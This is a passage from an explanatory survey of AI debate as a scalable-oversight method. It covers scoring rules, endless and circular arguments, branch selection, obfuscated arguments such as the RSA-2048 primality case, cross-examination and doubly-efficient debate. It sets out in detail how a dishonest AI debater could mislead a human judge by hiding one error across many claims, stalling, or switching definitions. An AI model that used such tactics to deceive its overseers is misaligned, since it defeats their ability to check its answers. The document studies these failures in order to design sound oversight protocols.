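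A developer couldn't easily notice the problem from the transcripts, because when both debaters are honest, the second also concedes at once, having nothing to object to. Demski added that such short debates would give the system little practice at refuting false objections, a skill it needs.

### The case for zero-sum payoffs

Kovařík had already argued against scoring rules of this kind in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*. His example is a debater who notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would have a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

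Suppose a debater can point out a fatal flaw, but doing so has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater would win 50% of the time by keeping quiet, and 55% of the time by pointing out the flaw if the judge isn't confused. A win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. If a confused judge declares a draw, which scores 0.5, pointing out the flaw has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, so the debater mentions it. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, the expected score is only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, so the debater keeps quiet.

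Kovařík worries that any departure from fully opposed payoffs makes a debater choose between exposing the opponent's flaws and protecting the reward both debaters share. This worry applies even to a penalty for confusing debates, which seems sensible and might well improve discussions between people. He suggests testing a new rule by imagining the debaters as greedy, extremely clever people and asking whether the rule would give them a conflict of interest.

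Demski's rule fails that test. Each successful reply adds 1 point and removes 2, so the debaters' combined score falls by 1. Two debaters who cared about their combined score would do best to say nothing. Under zero-sum rules, the combined score never changes, so they gain nothing by agreeing to keep quiet.

When a commenter raised the risk of collusion, Demski answered that the worry treats the training process too much like a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, a system trained only on its immediate payoff learns to defect, because training doesn't reward it for cooperating. But he accepted that Kovařík's criticism was relevant to his game whenever the debaters weren't already honest.

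Zero-sum payoffs have their own drawback, according to Demski. If the first debater gives the best answer, the second is supposed to look for a plausible lie, so the developer can't penalise all lying without breaking the game. His rule is meant to make both debaters honest, so if someone invented a tool to detect deceptive reasoning inside a model, a developer could use it to penalise lies from either side. He called this advantage fragile because it disappears if the second debater has to offer an answer before conceding. The second debater may then have to lie when the first answer is very good.

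### Why no scoring rule is enough

Shah argued that if every argument has a defeater, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium. His reasoning has three steps:

1. Under Demski's assumptions, a debater can tell that an argument is honest only because some honest arguments have no defeater.
2. If every honest argument has a false defeater, that difference disappears. All the debaters learn from the game is that any statement they make has a convincing reply.
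3. For any honest strategy, there should therefore be another that is at least sometimes dishonest and earns the same reward.

Honesty may still be an equilibrium, but the rewards give the debaters no reason to choose it. Shah expected that either the first debater would say something and the second would concede, or they would keep replying to each other, and the debate would never end or the last speaker would win.

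The argument is informal and concerns the worst case, in which the judge finds false replies just as convincing as true ones. If true replies convinced the judge even slightly more often, a scoring rule might be able to use the difference. The argument also covers only rewards based on the judge's reactions, so it doesn't apply to rewards based on a lie detector of the kind Demski imagined.

Demski accepted the argument for sufficiently intelligent debaters, who would know every plausible lie and know that their opponents knew them too. But he replied that false defeaters may be much harder to find during training than honest ones, even if they always exist. Training changes a system in small steps, and the first step from honesty towards lying is likely to produce clumsy lies that the opponent refutes. The system may never learn to lie well, even if skilful lies would win, because it would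 have to learn the whole skill in one step.

A different commenter doubted that honest replies are easier to find. Suppose someone who has read popular books on quantum mechanics spends a week questioning two superintelligent systems and then takes a mathematical test. One system wants the person to do well and the other wants them to fail, but they don't know which is which. The commenter expected the person to do poorly, because a few well-chosen half-truths can ruin someone's understanding of such a subject, and explaining what is wrong with a misleading argument often takes longer than making it. Nobody ran this test, but Demski's reply depends on how such contests turn out. He admitted that it would be difficult to gain confidence in the reply's assumptions. Those assumptions also have to hold for very capable debaters, who would be the best at finding false defeaters.

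This reply undercuts Demski's scoring rule, which included the penalty of 2 to deter debaters who could go on lying forever. If convincing lies are always available, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, and the penalty may only deter honest debaters from replying. If lies are hard to find during training, liars run out of replies anyway and the penalty isn't needed. Demski concluded that the situation would have to be "pretty weird" for his rule to be useful. He still thought that a liar who keeps arguing for a chance at the last word could be a real problem, but probably not one that this penalty can solve.

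## Arguments that are valid at every step but never reach a checkable claim

A dishonest debater can build an endless chain of support as well as the endless chains of attack described in the last section, where each reply defeated the one before it. Bob backs a false claim with a second false claim, backs that with a third, and never says anything the judge can check. Shah's proof rules this out only by assuming that Bob must dispute one of Alice's subclaims. Demski said he would have rejected the proof for his own version of debate, in which Bob may ignore her subclaims and argue for something else.

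### Two answers to 2 + 2

In Demski's deliberately trivial example, a judge has to work out what 2 + 2 equals. The judge can count up and down by 1 and knows that adding 0 changes nothing, but can't do other sums unaided.

Alice answers that 2 + 2 = 4. She says that one less than 2 is 1, one more than 2 is 3, and 1 + 3 = 4. The total can't have changed, since she took 1 from one number and gave it to the other. If the judge isn't sure that 1 + 3 = 4, she repeats the move and arrives at 0 + 4 = 4, which the judge accepts.

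Bob answers 5. He says that 2 + 3 = 6 and that 3 is one more than 2, so 2 + 2 must be one less than 6, which is 5. If Alice disputes 2 + 3 = 6, he supports it in the same way with 2 + 4 = 7, then supports that with 2 + 5 = 8, and so on. In general, he claims that 2 + *n* = *n* + 3 and supports it with

2 + (*n* + 1) = *n* + 4.

Each of these steps is valid. If 2 + 3 were 6, then 2 + 2 would be 5. Bob's tree even has leaves, such as "3 is one more than 2" and "5 is one less than 6", and they are all true. A judge who checked a thousand leaves at random would find nothing wrong, because the false claims all lie on the one branch that never ends.

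Now suppose the second number has to get smaller at each step. Bob can no longer support 2 + 2 = 5 with 2 + 3 = 6, so he has to use 2 + 1 = 4. If the judge accepts that, Bob has to support it with 2 + 0 = 3, which the judge rejects immediately. Alice can still support 2 + 2 = 4 with 2 + 1 = 3, and support that with 2 + 0 = 2.

### Endless, circular, too deep or false

An argument tree is well-founded if it has no endless branch. When every claim has finitely many subclaims, a well-founded tree is finite. If it were infinite, at least one subclaim of the top claim would have infinitely many claims below it. The same would be true of at least one of that subclaim's own subclaims, and so on, forming an endless branch. An argument is ungrounded if each step looks valid but some branch never reaches a leaf.

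The table separates two kinds of ungrounded argument from two kinds of finite argument that can also cause trouble in a debate.

| Problem | Example | What the judge finds by following it |
|---|---|---|
| Endless branch | 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6, because 2 + 4 = 7, and so on | A new claim every time |
| Circle | 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6, because 2 + 2 = 5 | The original claim again |
| Finite tree, too deep for the debate | 2 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,002, lowering the second number by 1 at each step | A true leaf after a million steps |
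| Finite tree with a false leaf | 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 1 = 4, because 2 + 0 = 3 | A false leaf after two steps |

Both steps of the circular argument are valid. If 2 + 3 is 6, then 2 + 2 is 5, and if 2 + 2 is 5, then 2 + 3 is 6. The argument's tree has an endless branch on which the two claims alternate. A judge can notice the repetition by reading the whole transcript, at least if Bob doesn't reword his claims, but not by checking one step at a time.

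Checking every step isn't enough, because an argument can continue forever without reaching a leaf. In a finite tree with valid steps, a false claim at the top leads down to a false leaf, as it did when Alice miscounted the primes. Bob's tree goes from 2 + 2 = 5 to 2 + 3 = 6 to 2 + 4 = 7 and so on, without ever reaching a leaf. Reading more of the tree doesn't reveal the problem, because the first hundred levels would look the same if the argument ended in a leaf at level 101.

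Alice knows at every step which of Bob's claims is false, and she says so, but he always has another claim to support it.

### Steering the debate into a rival argument

The outcome in Demski's example depends on which of two argument trees the debate explores. Bob loses within two steps if it explores Alice's tree, but if it explores his own, he can't lose until the debate ends.

Bob therefore never engages with Alice's argument. When she asks which of her assumptions is wrong, he says he doesn't know. He says her argument tree may be huge and take him a long time to examine, but his own argument shows that hers must contain a mistake. He adds that if she thinks it is always possible to name the faulty assumption, she should name the one in his argument. If she then disputes 2 + 3 = 6, the debate moves to his tree.

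Shah thought that by building up his own case instead of objecting to Alice's, Bob in effect concedes that her argument would probably survive further debate. Shah called this a bad sign for Bob, though not a guarantee that he loses. Demski replied that Bob could tell the judge he is conceding nothing, because Alice may have hidden a contradiction deep in her tree or pushed it off to infinity.

Demski's point is hard to dismiss because honest debaters sometimes need the same excuse. A debater can know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the flaw in a long argument for it. If the judge always treats "I can't tell you which step is wrong" as a concession, dishonest debaters can win by making their arguments long.

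Barnes and colleagues found a similar pattern in debates between people on physics questions. Dishonest debaters often split the problem up in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking the dishonest side's framework than when they presented their own. The researchers responded by requiring both debaters to make a constructive argument and letting each attack the other's. This guarantees that Alice's tree is presented, but the debate may still not follow it.

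### Asking how long the argument is

Alice can ask Bob how many levels his tree has. If he says a thousand and the debate has no time limit, she can keep disputing his claims until he reaches 2 + 1,002 = 1,005. He then has to either present that claim as a leaf or admit that he gave the wrong number.

A debate that must end at some unknown point helps her much less. Suppose it stops after each step with a probability of 1%, so that it lasts 100 steps on average. It then reaches level 1,000 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so Bob can promise a leaf at that level with almost no risk. To deter him, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be about 23,000 times what he gains by making it. Even then, he could promise a leaf at level 2,000 instead.

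The dishonest debater could also avoid the question if the rules let debaters choose what to respond to. In one free-form debate about an iceberg melting in a tub of water, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand in order to stall. He asked what "the density varying" meant, then asked his own question to regain control of the conversation. A judge reading the exchange could easily have mistaken this for a fair request for clarification.

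### Who chooses the branch

The early 2020 rules of Barnes and colleagues limit the depth of the debate, which seems like it should prevent all this. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four short claims and then objects to parts of the other's argument. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections against them. The next round is about one of the challenged objections, and the depth limit falls by 1. The judge rules when the limit reaches 0 or neither debater has challenged an objection.

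The researchers had no agreed method for choosing which objection the next round would address, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose. Demski pointed out that Bob can then always pick Alice's objection to his own argument, so the debate follows his endless tree rather than her finite one.

To see how this can hurt Alice, suppose the judge can follow only arguments that change the second number by 1, and the depth limit is 12. Alice can prove 2 + 2 = 4 in two steps. She supports it with 2 + 1 = 3, and Bob supports 2 + 2 = 5 with 2 + 3 = 6. Each objects to the other's claim.

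If Alice chooses, the next round is about 2 + 1 = 3, then 2 + 0 = 2, which settles the dispute. If Bob chooses, the next round is about 2 + 3 = 6, then 2 + 4 = 7, and after ten rounds they are arguing about whether 2 + 12 is 14 or 15. Alice would now need twelve steps to get down to 2 + 0, and she has two left. She could not have avoided this by leaving 2 + 3 = 6 unchallenged, because the judge would then have assumed there was no obvious objection.

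In this version, the honest side's claims get harder to prove as Bob's branch gets longer. With Demski's original split, which subtracts 1 from the first number, Alice needs only two steps no matter how large the second number is, and she could still win in Bob's tree. A dishonest debater who can choose the branch would look for one where the truth gets harder to establish.

A member of the team that wrote the rules told Demski that endless trees are a problem only when no answer has a tree that fits within the depth limit. If one answer has such a tree, it should beat any answer whose trees are all deeper. The example shows that this holds only if the debate follows the shallow tree. Alice's answer has a tree of depth 2 and the limit is 12, but Bob still reaches a claim she has no time to settle. The team member accepted that debaters have no incentive to be honest about something they know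 if no argument for it ends in time.

*Debate update*, published at the end of 2020, suggests having each debater propose a branch and picking one at random. This gives Alice a chance in every round, but it created a problem the researchers called looping. Whenever Bob wins the draw, he returns the debate to a question it has already covered. Suppose Alice needs ten choices to get from the top claim to a leaf, and Bob goes back to the top whenever he wins. She then has to win ten draws in a row, which takes 2¹¹ − 2 = 2,046 rounds on average. If Bob could only hold the debate at its current level, she would need about 20.

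To fix this, the researchers required a debater to give up a small part of their score to decide where the debate goes next. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do so. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. In a debate with no time limit, Bob then has little reason to loop, since each loop lowers his score and Alice eventually gets her ten choices. If time can run out, the deduction has to be larger, because Bob might benefit from stalling if the judge then guesses in his favor.

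But Alice loses points too. If a win is worth one point more than a loss and each choice deducts 0.01 points, she would lose more by going down more than 100 levels than she would gain by winning, even if she reached a leaf that proves her right.

### Keeping Bob in Alice's tree

The simplest fix is to make Shah's assumption a rule, so that Bob must dispute one of Alice's subclaims. This works when Alice speaks first and has a finite tree. If the liar speaks first, the rule hurts the honest debater. Suppose Bob opens with 2 + 2 = 5 and Alice may dispute only his subclaims. She disputes 2 + 3 = 6, then 2 + 4 = 7, and the rule keeps her in the endless tree. She could prove in two steps that 2 + 2 = 4, but the rule forbids rival arguments.

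The rule also excludes sound objections that don't point to a particular step. Suppose someone proposes a hundred-part machine that gives out more energy than it takes in. A physicist knows it can't work, because energy is conserved, but may be unable to say which part's description is wrong.

Shah's other suggestion was to explore both arguments in parallel, which takes only twice the work. In one thread Bob picks which of Alice's subclaims to dispute, and in the other Alice picks which of Bob's to dispute. Alice's thread ends at a true leaf after two steps, while Bob's is still going. Demski agreed that this would be easy to add to the rules. It doesn't matter who speaks first, but the judge must rule for the side whose argument has ended.

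The total work stays at double only if each thread sticks to one debater's tree. If Bob may answer 1 + 3 = 4 with another rival argument, and the rules split the debate again at every level, ten levels produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 threads. Exploring both trees also doesn't help a true answer whose own tree is too deep for the debate, because both threads are still unfinished when time runs out and the judge has to guess.

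### Making every argument end

Demski suggested that in an endless debate, the judge could assume that a debater who repeatedly dodges a question is lying. This requires a judge who can tell a dodge from a genuine request for clarification, which the iceberg example suggests is difficult. It could also punish honest debaters who don't know the answer or who think the question rests on a mistake. Under a milder penalty suggested by Barnes and colleagues, a debater who won't say whether a claim is true can't later use that claim in an argument.

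The member of the rules team also told Demski that cross-examination, in which a debater questions earlier copies of the opponent, could in effect commit each side to a complete argument tree in advance. Each debater could then point to the weakest claim in the other's tree, or to a branch that never ends. But very large trees would need debaters with unlimited computing power.

A more direct fix is to give every claim a size, like the shrinking second number in Demski's example. The size is a whole number, each subclaim must have a smaller size than the claim it supports, and a claim of size 0 must be a leaf. Whole numbers can't decrease forever, so every branch ends. Computer scientists use the same method to prove that a program will stop. The judge can rule out endless branches and circles by comparing two sizes at each step, without seeing the whole tree.

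Bob could still give 2 + 2 = 5 a size of a million, and the debate would end before he reached a leaf, so the opening size also has to fit within the length of the debate. With a limit of 12, he might give 2 + 2 = 5 a size of 12, 2 + 3 = 6 a size of 11, and so on until he reaches 2 + 14 = 17 with a size of 0. By giving it a size of 0, he has promised that it is a leaf, so he loses if the judge can't check it.

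This rule is stricter than counting down the rounds. Under the 2020 rules, and under Christiano's rule in reply to *How should AI debate be judged?*, the judge still has to form an opinion about whatever claim is left at the end. Declared sizes put the burden on the debater who made the claim. Alice still needs the same protection from Bob's choice of branch, so the rule has to apply to each debater's supporting argument and not to her objections to Bob's. Otherwise Bob could lead her to 2 + 12 and demand that she prove the total is 14 in two steps.

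How much the rule excludes depends on how we measure size. If the numbers in a claim have to get smaller, a debater can't support 9 × 7 = 63 with 10 × 7 = 70 and 70 − 7 = 63, even though the argument is valid, because it uses larger numbers. Measuring size by the number of levels left in the tree allows this argument. Alice doesn't have to know the exact depth of her tree, because she can declare the largest size the debate permits, as long as she is sure it is large enough.

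For some true claims, no one can declare in advance a limit on the size of the argument. Suppose Alice says that counting down from any whole number eventually reaches 0, and Bob may choose the number. Each choice leads to a finite argument, but whatever size she declared at the start, he can choose a number that needs more steps. The rules could let her declare the size after he chooses, which solves the problem in principle. But if he chooses a billion and the debate has a hundred rounds, she still needs a shorter argument than counting down.

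With these limits in place, Bob's argument for a false answer must contain a false leaf or a step the judge can see is invalid. Alice can lead the judge to the mistake when the argument is about 2 + 2, but in a tree with a million leaves, she may not know which branch to take.

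## Finite arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even if every argument has to end within the debate, Alice still has to find the false claim in Bob's argument. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often make this impossible by using what they called an obfuscated argument. Such an argument is finite and has a flaw, but neither debater can feasibly find it, even if both know it exists.

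The correct answer may still have a good argument tree, and Alice may know it, so Shah's proof that an honest first speaker wins is unaffected. But the case for debate also relies on a liar losing because the opponent disputes a false subclaim at every level, and an honest opponent who can't tell which subclaim is false has to guess.

### Debates between physics experts

The problem emerged from the human debates that Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues began at OpenAI in 2019. The debaters were people who knew a lot of physics, including contractors and sometimes Barnes herself. In each debate, one person argued honestly for the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one.

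The first judges came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and many rushed through the work. The team later hired judges through a similar service, Positly, and required them to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected people who paid attention but would still find the debate questions hard.

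Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding more than calculation. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. It stays the same. The team dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed what happens but nobody could explain why.

Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not just a slight statistical one.

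### Shifting definitions and cross-examination

The rules that made debaters focus on one claim at a time also gave dishonest debaters a new way to mislead, because the 250-character limit on each argument left many terms ambiguous.

In one debate, Bob, the dishonest debater, argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't change, or only the ice, whose displacement does increase. Neither definition makes both steps true, but Bob can defend each step by switching definitions. If Alice, the honest debater, disputes the increase, he says he meant only the ice. If she disputes the spill, he says he meant the ice and the air.

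The team's solution was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Bob each time he makes a statement. Alice can later ask that copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and the copy doesn't know which step she plans to dispute.

- If the copy says that it means only the ice, Alice disputes the step from greater displacement to spilled water.
- If the copy says that it includes the air, she disputes the increase in displacement.
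- If the copy answers differently when she asks again, she shows the judge the contradiction.

If Bob refuses to answer, Alice rephrases the question and shows the judge that he is being evasive. Since nobody can copy a human debater, the team suggested asking a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement.

Other changes dealt with misleading framing and overconfidence. If Bob's claims were all true but gave the wrong impression, Alice could move the debate to which answer the claims supported better. The team also changed how it scored debaters who disagreed about probabilities. Suppose Alice correctly says a claim has a 98% chance of being true, but Bob says 99.99%. If the debater closer to the outcome wins, Bob wins 98% of the time.

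A logarithmic scoring rule fixes this. If the claim is true, Bob leads by ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02. If it is false, Alice leads by ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. On average, Alice leads by about 0.09.

In theory, cross-examination makes debate more powerful. Debaters with unlimited computing power can use it to settle any problem in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. But real debaters have limited computing power and can't search a proof that long for an error.

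### Which pipe squirts farther?

Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it squirts equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also make a case for one of the pipes:

1. By Bernoulli's principle, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster.
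2. The pressure is therefore higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
4. Water therefore squirts farther from that pipe.

As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't point to the flaw. A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on that, because the judge would have to compare two whole arguments. They expected judges to do this badly in subjects they don't understand, and debate was supposed to make such comparisons unnecessary.

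The team then built larger obfuscated arguments for questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. *Debate update* reports no easy way to find the flaws other than checking every claim. A reader noticed that in the argument about the ball, the honest debater doubted every part equally, just as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can do this. Its members had made several such arguments, looked them over and concluded that a person could get good at it with practice. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

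Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that playing a debate optimally might take too much computation. The new observation was that people could create such situations in ordinary language, and that the result looked much like honest debate.

### Spreading one error over many claims

*Debate update* gives a recipe that works in formal logic. Suppose Bob has to defend a false claim *F*. He picks another claim, *A*, that both debaters consider 50% likely, and argues:

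1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

The two claims together would establish *F*, so the judge accepts the inference. But *F* is false, and exactly one of the claims is false. If *A* is true, the second claim is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false and the second is true by the usual rules of logic. Alice knows all this but has only a 50% chance of disputing the right claim.

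Bob can split each claim again. To support *A*, he picks another claim, *B*, that has a 50% chance of being true. He then argues that *B* implies *A*, and that if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true. He splits the other claim from the first split in the same way, using a new claim *C*. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten levels he has 1,024 claims, and any one of them is almost certainly true.

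In an ordinary debate, Bob looks for a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim has to support his answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. He then defends it in the same way.

Counting problems allow a similar trick. Suppose both debaters know the exact total for a huge range but can only estimate the totals for large parts of it. Bob gives a total that is 8 too high. He estimates each half and raises both estimates slightly so that they add up to his total. On average, each half is 4 too high, each quarter 2 too high, and so on. If the estimates are good, ten halvings leave 1,024 short ranges with only about eight errors among them. Alice has to guess at each split, so she has less than a 1% chance of ending at an error.

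### Is 10,403 a prime number?

The best-known example uses prime numbers. Suppose Bob claims that 10,403 is prime, and Alice wants to show that it isn't.

She can show that 10,403 isn't prime without finding a factor. If *n* is an odd prime, 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*, but for *n* = 10,403 the remainder is 9,296. The calculation takes 13 squarings and a few doublings if she keeps only the remainder at each step. The Miller–Rabin test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their version of the example, refines this idea.

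Bob ignores the test and argues from divisors. Any number that isn't prime has a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, which for 10,403 is just under 102. So he has to rule out the 100 numbers from 2 to 101. He divides them into ten intervals (2 to 11, 12 to 21, and so on up to 92 to 101) and claims that each contains no divisor of 10,403, which is true of nine of them.

For a number this small, Alice can find the flaw. She tries the 26 primes up to 101 and finds that 10,403 = 101 × 103. She disputes the last interval, Bob claims that none of its ten numbers is a divisor, and she disputes his claim about 101. The judge divides 10,403 by 101 and rules for her.

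If she couldn't do the search, she would have to guess. She would have a one in ten chance of choosing the right interval, then the same chance of choosing the right number, so she would succeed about once in 100 debates. In general, if each round offers *q* claims, one of them false, a debater who guesses for *d* rounds succeeds about once in *q*<sup>*d*</sup> debates.

*Debate update* uses RSA-2048, a published number with two very large prime factors. Its size makes the search hopeless, although the test remains easy.

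| | 10,403 | RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal digits | 5 | 617 |
| Squarings needed for the test | 13 | 2,047 |
| Possible divisors up to the square root | 100 | about 10³⁰⁸ |
| Rounds, with ten intervals in each | 2 | about 308 |
| Chance of guessing the false claims | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10³⁰⁸ |

A computer that tried a trillion divisors a second would need about 10²⁸⁸ years to try them all. Mathematicians know much faster ways to factor numbers, but none is fast enough for numbers as large as those used in cryptography. If Alice could reliably tell which of Bob's intervals contained a factor, she could break RSA, a widely used encryption system whose security depends on factoring being hard.

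Bob doesn't need to know the factors either. He only has to keep dividing the intervals and claiming that they contain no factor, which takes almost no computation.

Much smaller trees would also be a problem for training. If a debate had six rounds with ten claims in each, and Alice had to guess which claim was flawed every round, she would expose the flaw in only about one debate in a million. In the rest, Bob would earn the reward for a false answer.

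### What the judge can infer from silence

Under the rule that Christiano proposed in reply to Demski, the judge accepts a claim if the opponent doesn't challenge it successfully. Bob can exploit this rule by saying that if RSA-2048 had a factor, Alice would have named it. But factoring is hard, and the judge has no reason to think Alice could have found a factor in the time available, so her failure to name one isn't evidence for Bob.

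Suppose the judge instead lets Alice win by saying, "One of these claims is false, but I can't tell which." Bob can then say the same about a sound argument. If Alice presents a proof that her test is reliable, he can say that the proof contains a mistake but is too long for him to find it.

Suppose Alice and Bob each make an argument with 1,000 steps, and the only false step is one of Bob's. A judge who checks one random step of each argument will find no error in Alice's and has a 99.9% chance of finding none in Bob's. To have a 95% chance of finding Bob's error, the judge would have to check 950 of his steps. The debate would then save the judge almost no work, and both debaters might as well write out their arguments in full for a model trained to imitate a human judge to check.

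A judge that refused to accept any long argument that depends on every step being true would rule out many correct arguments, including the case for a sound pull request if that case depends on a thousand facts. The honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. One had about 30 claims even though the researchers had expanded less than half of it.

On the claim where the debaters disagreed most, the honest side gave a probability of about 100% and the dishonest side 96%. If 30 claims each had an independent 4% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error would be about 71%, even though a 4% doubt about any one of them sounds reasonable. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

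### Attempts to get round the problem

One approach is to teach judges to recognise obfuscated arguments, which would probably work for RSA-2048. The proof that a primality test works is fairly short, and finding a mistake in it would be much easier than factoring the number. If Bob can't find a mistake, that is good evidence that there isn't one. Barnes and Christiano therefore didn't expect this example to cause trouble.

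They were more worried about cases where Alice can't convince the judge that a flaw would have been easy to find. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might be suspicious of a complicated argument about forces, because arguments about energy are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Even an expert may know only from experience that an approach tends to get messy, which is hard to justify to a judge.

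Asking whether an argument matches how the debater reached the conclusion doesn't help either. An honest expert may have used intuition and shortcuts that the judge can't follow, and would then have to construct a different argument for the debate.

A reader of *Debate update* suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments at the start and then quote from each other's. One of the researchers agreed that this would work and said it was close to how they would run debates in practice. But the method restricts debate to arguments short enough to write out. It covers the complexity class MA, which contains problems whose proofs a polynomial-time program can check using random numbers. The researchers had hoped to reach PSPACE or even NEXP, where the full argument can be exponentially long.

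Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can generally trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if there were one. A random search would do so if the argument is small, or if it would take many errors to make the conclusion false, as in the computations that *How to Avoid Debate* covers. Later protocols build on this idea, but Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions aren't supported by such small or robust arguments.

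*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way for Alice to show that Bob is bluffing. She secretly picks two large primes and asks a fresh copy of Bob whether a certain interval contains a factor of their product. With small numbers, she might pick 107 and 109 and ask about 11,663. If the copy says no when one of her primes is in the interval, the debate moves to that question, and she wins by revealing the prime.

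This requires Alice to create a question together with its answer, and Bob must be unable to distinguish that question from the ones that come up in real debates. Neither is always possible. For example, some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is very hard to reverse, have solutions that anyone can check, but creating a new puzzle together with its solution is itself too hard.

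A reader pointed out that the copy of Bob could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against him only if the planted question were about as hard as the original, a condition the researchers had no useful way to formalise.

Another suggestion in the same discussion was to give one debater more computing power, then the other, and see whether the verdict changes. This could expose an answer that seems good only because nobody has searched hard enough for a flaw. It doesn't help with RSA-2048, where even much more searching would probably find nothing.

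The problem may not be solvable for every kind of argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that if a claim has only fragile arguments, no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can greatly reduce the work needed to find a flaw. Buhl and colleagues still list a solution to obfuscated arguments as a requirement of their safety case.

### Why amplification has the same problem

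Iterated amplification has no dishonest debater, but it can go wrong in the same way if someone splits a question badly. Suppose a human wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and asks an AI assistant whether each of many intervals contains a factor. The assistant can't tell, but "no" is almost always the right answer, so it says "no" every time. The human wrongly concludes that the number is prime, and training teaches the model to repeat this conclusion. If the human had asked the assistant to run a primality test instead, it would have helped produce the right answer.

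In the comments on *Debate update*, one of the researchers said that amplification's equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. The human can't always tell such a decomposition from a good one without expanding the whole tree. In a debate, Alice can at least object that the conclusion is false and present the primality test, but amplification has no opponent to raise that objection.

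## Protocols that do not require the honest debater to find the flaw

Obfuscated arguments work because nobody writes out most of the argument, so the honest debater has to guess where the flaw is. Researchers have since tried two changes to the rules. In both, Alice defends an answer, Bob checks it, and either may be dishonest. The first makes Alice write out the whole argument so Bob can check every line. The second lets Bob say how likely each claim is to be false without having to say which one is false.

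### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* takes the first approach. Its main protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the reasoning that leads to her answer.
2. Bob names a step he says is wrong, or accepts the answer.
3. The judge checks that one step.

If the full argument has *T* steps, the honest debater can win with about *T* log *T* steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The name "doubly-efficient" refers to these limits on both the honest debater's work and the judge's.

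Obfuscation fails here because Bob can read Alice's steps in order and stop at the first wrong one. Every step is small enough for a human to judge, and the theorem assumes that the debaters can predict that judgment. If Alice falsely claims that 10,403 is prime and lists 100 possible divisors, Bob stops at 101, which divides it. For a number with 617 digits, the list would be too long to finish, so she can't use this argument.

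The drawback is that somebody has to write everything down. In the dispute over code, Alice would have to document every part of the pull request in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. That may be feasible for a thousand facts, but not for a tree with ten claims under each claim and 20 levels, which has 10²⁰ leaves. A recursive debate would cover only one branch of that tree, in 200 claims. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also points out that a very capable system may reach answers by computations that have no written version short enough for people to check.

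### When people disagree about a step

Human judgement is often noisy, so the same work includes a version of the protocol that allows for this. In its example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice reviews the published trials and leaves out any with clear flaws. People may disagree about which flaws are clear, so she states how likely a human is to call a particular trial flawed, say 75%. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the trial flawed is close enough to 75%.

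If Bob doesn't dispute it, the review still needs a yes or no before it can continue, and a debater who could choose the outcome could cheat. *AI safety via debate* had raised the same problem for simulations with random noise. To prevent this, the protocol has a fresh copy of each debater pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, then adds the two numbers and drops any whole part. If the copies pick 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.75, so the trial counts as flawed. As long as one copy picks at random, the result is random and the other copy can't influence it.

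Small errors can still add up. In a review with 1,000 judgements, Alice could shift each probability by a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice, and in the worst case move the final probability from 0 to 1. The theorem therefore applies only if an error in the human judgements changes the final probability by at most *K* times as much. The number of ratings the judge needs grows with *K*². Even for *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step. This number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but a practical version would need far smaller constants.

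### Prover-estimator debate

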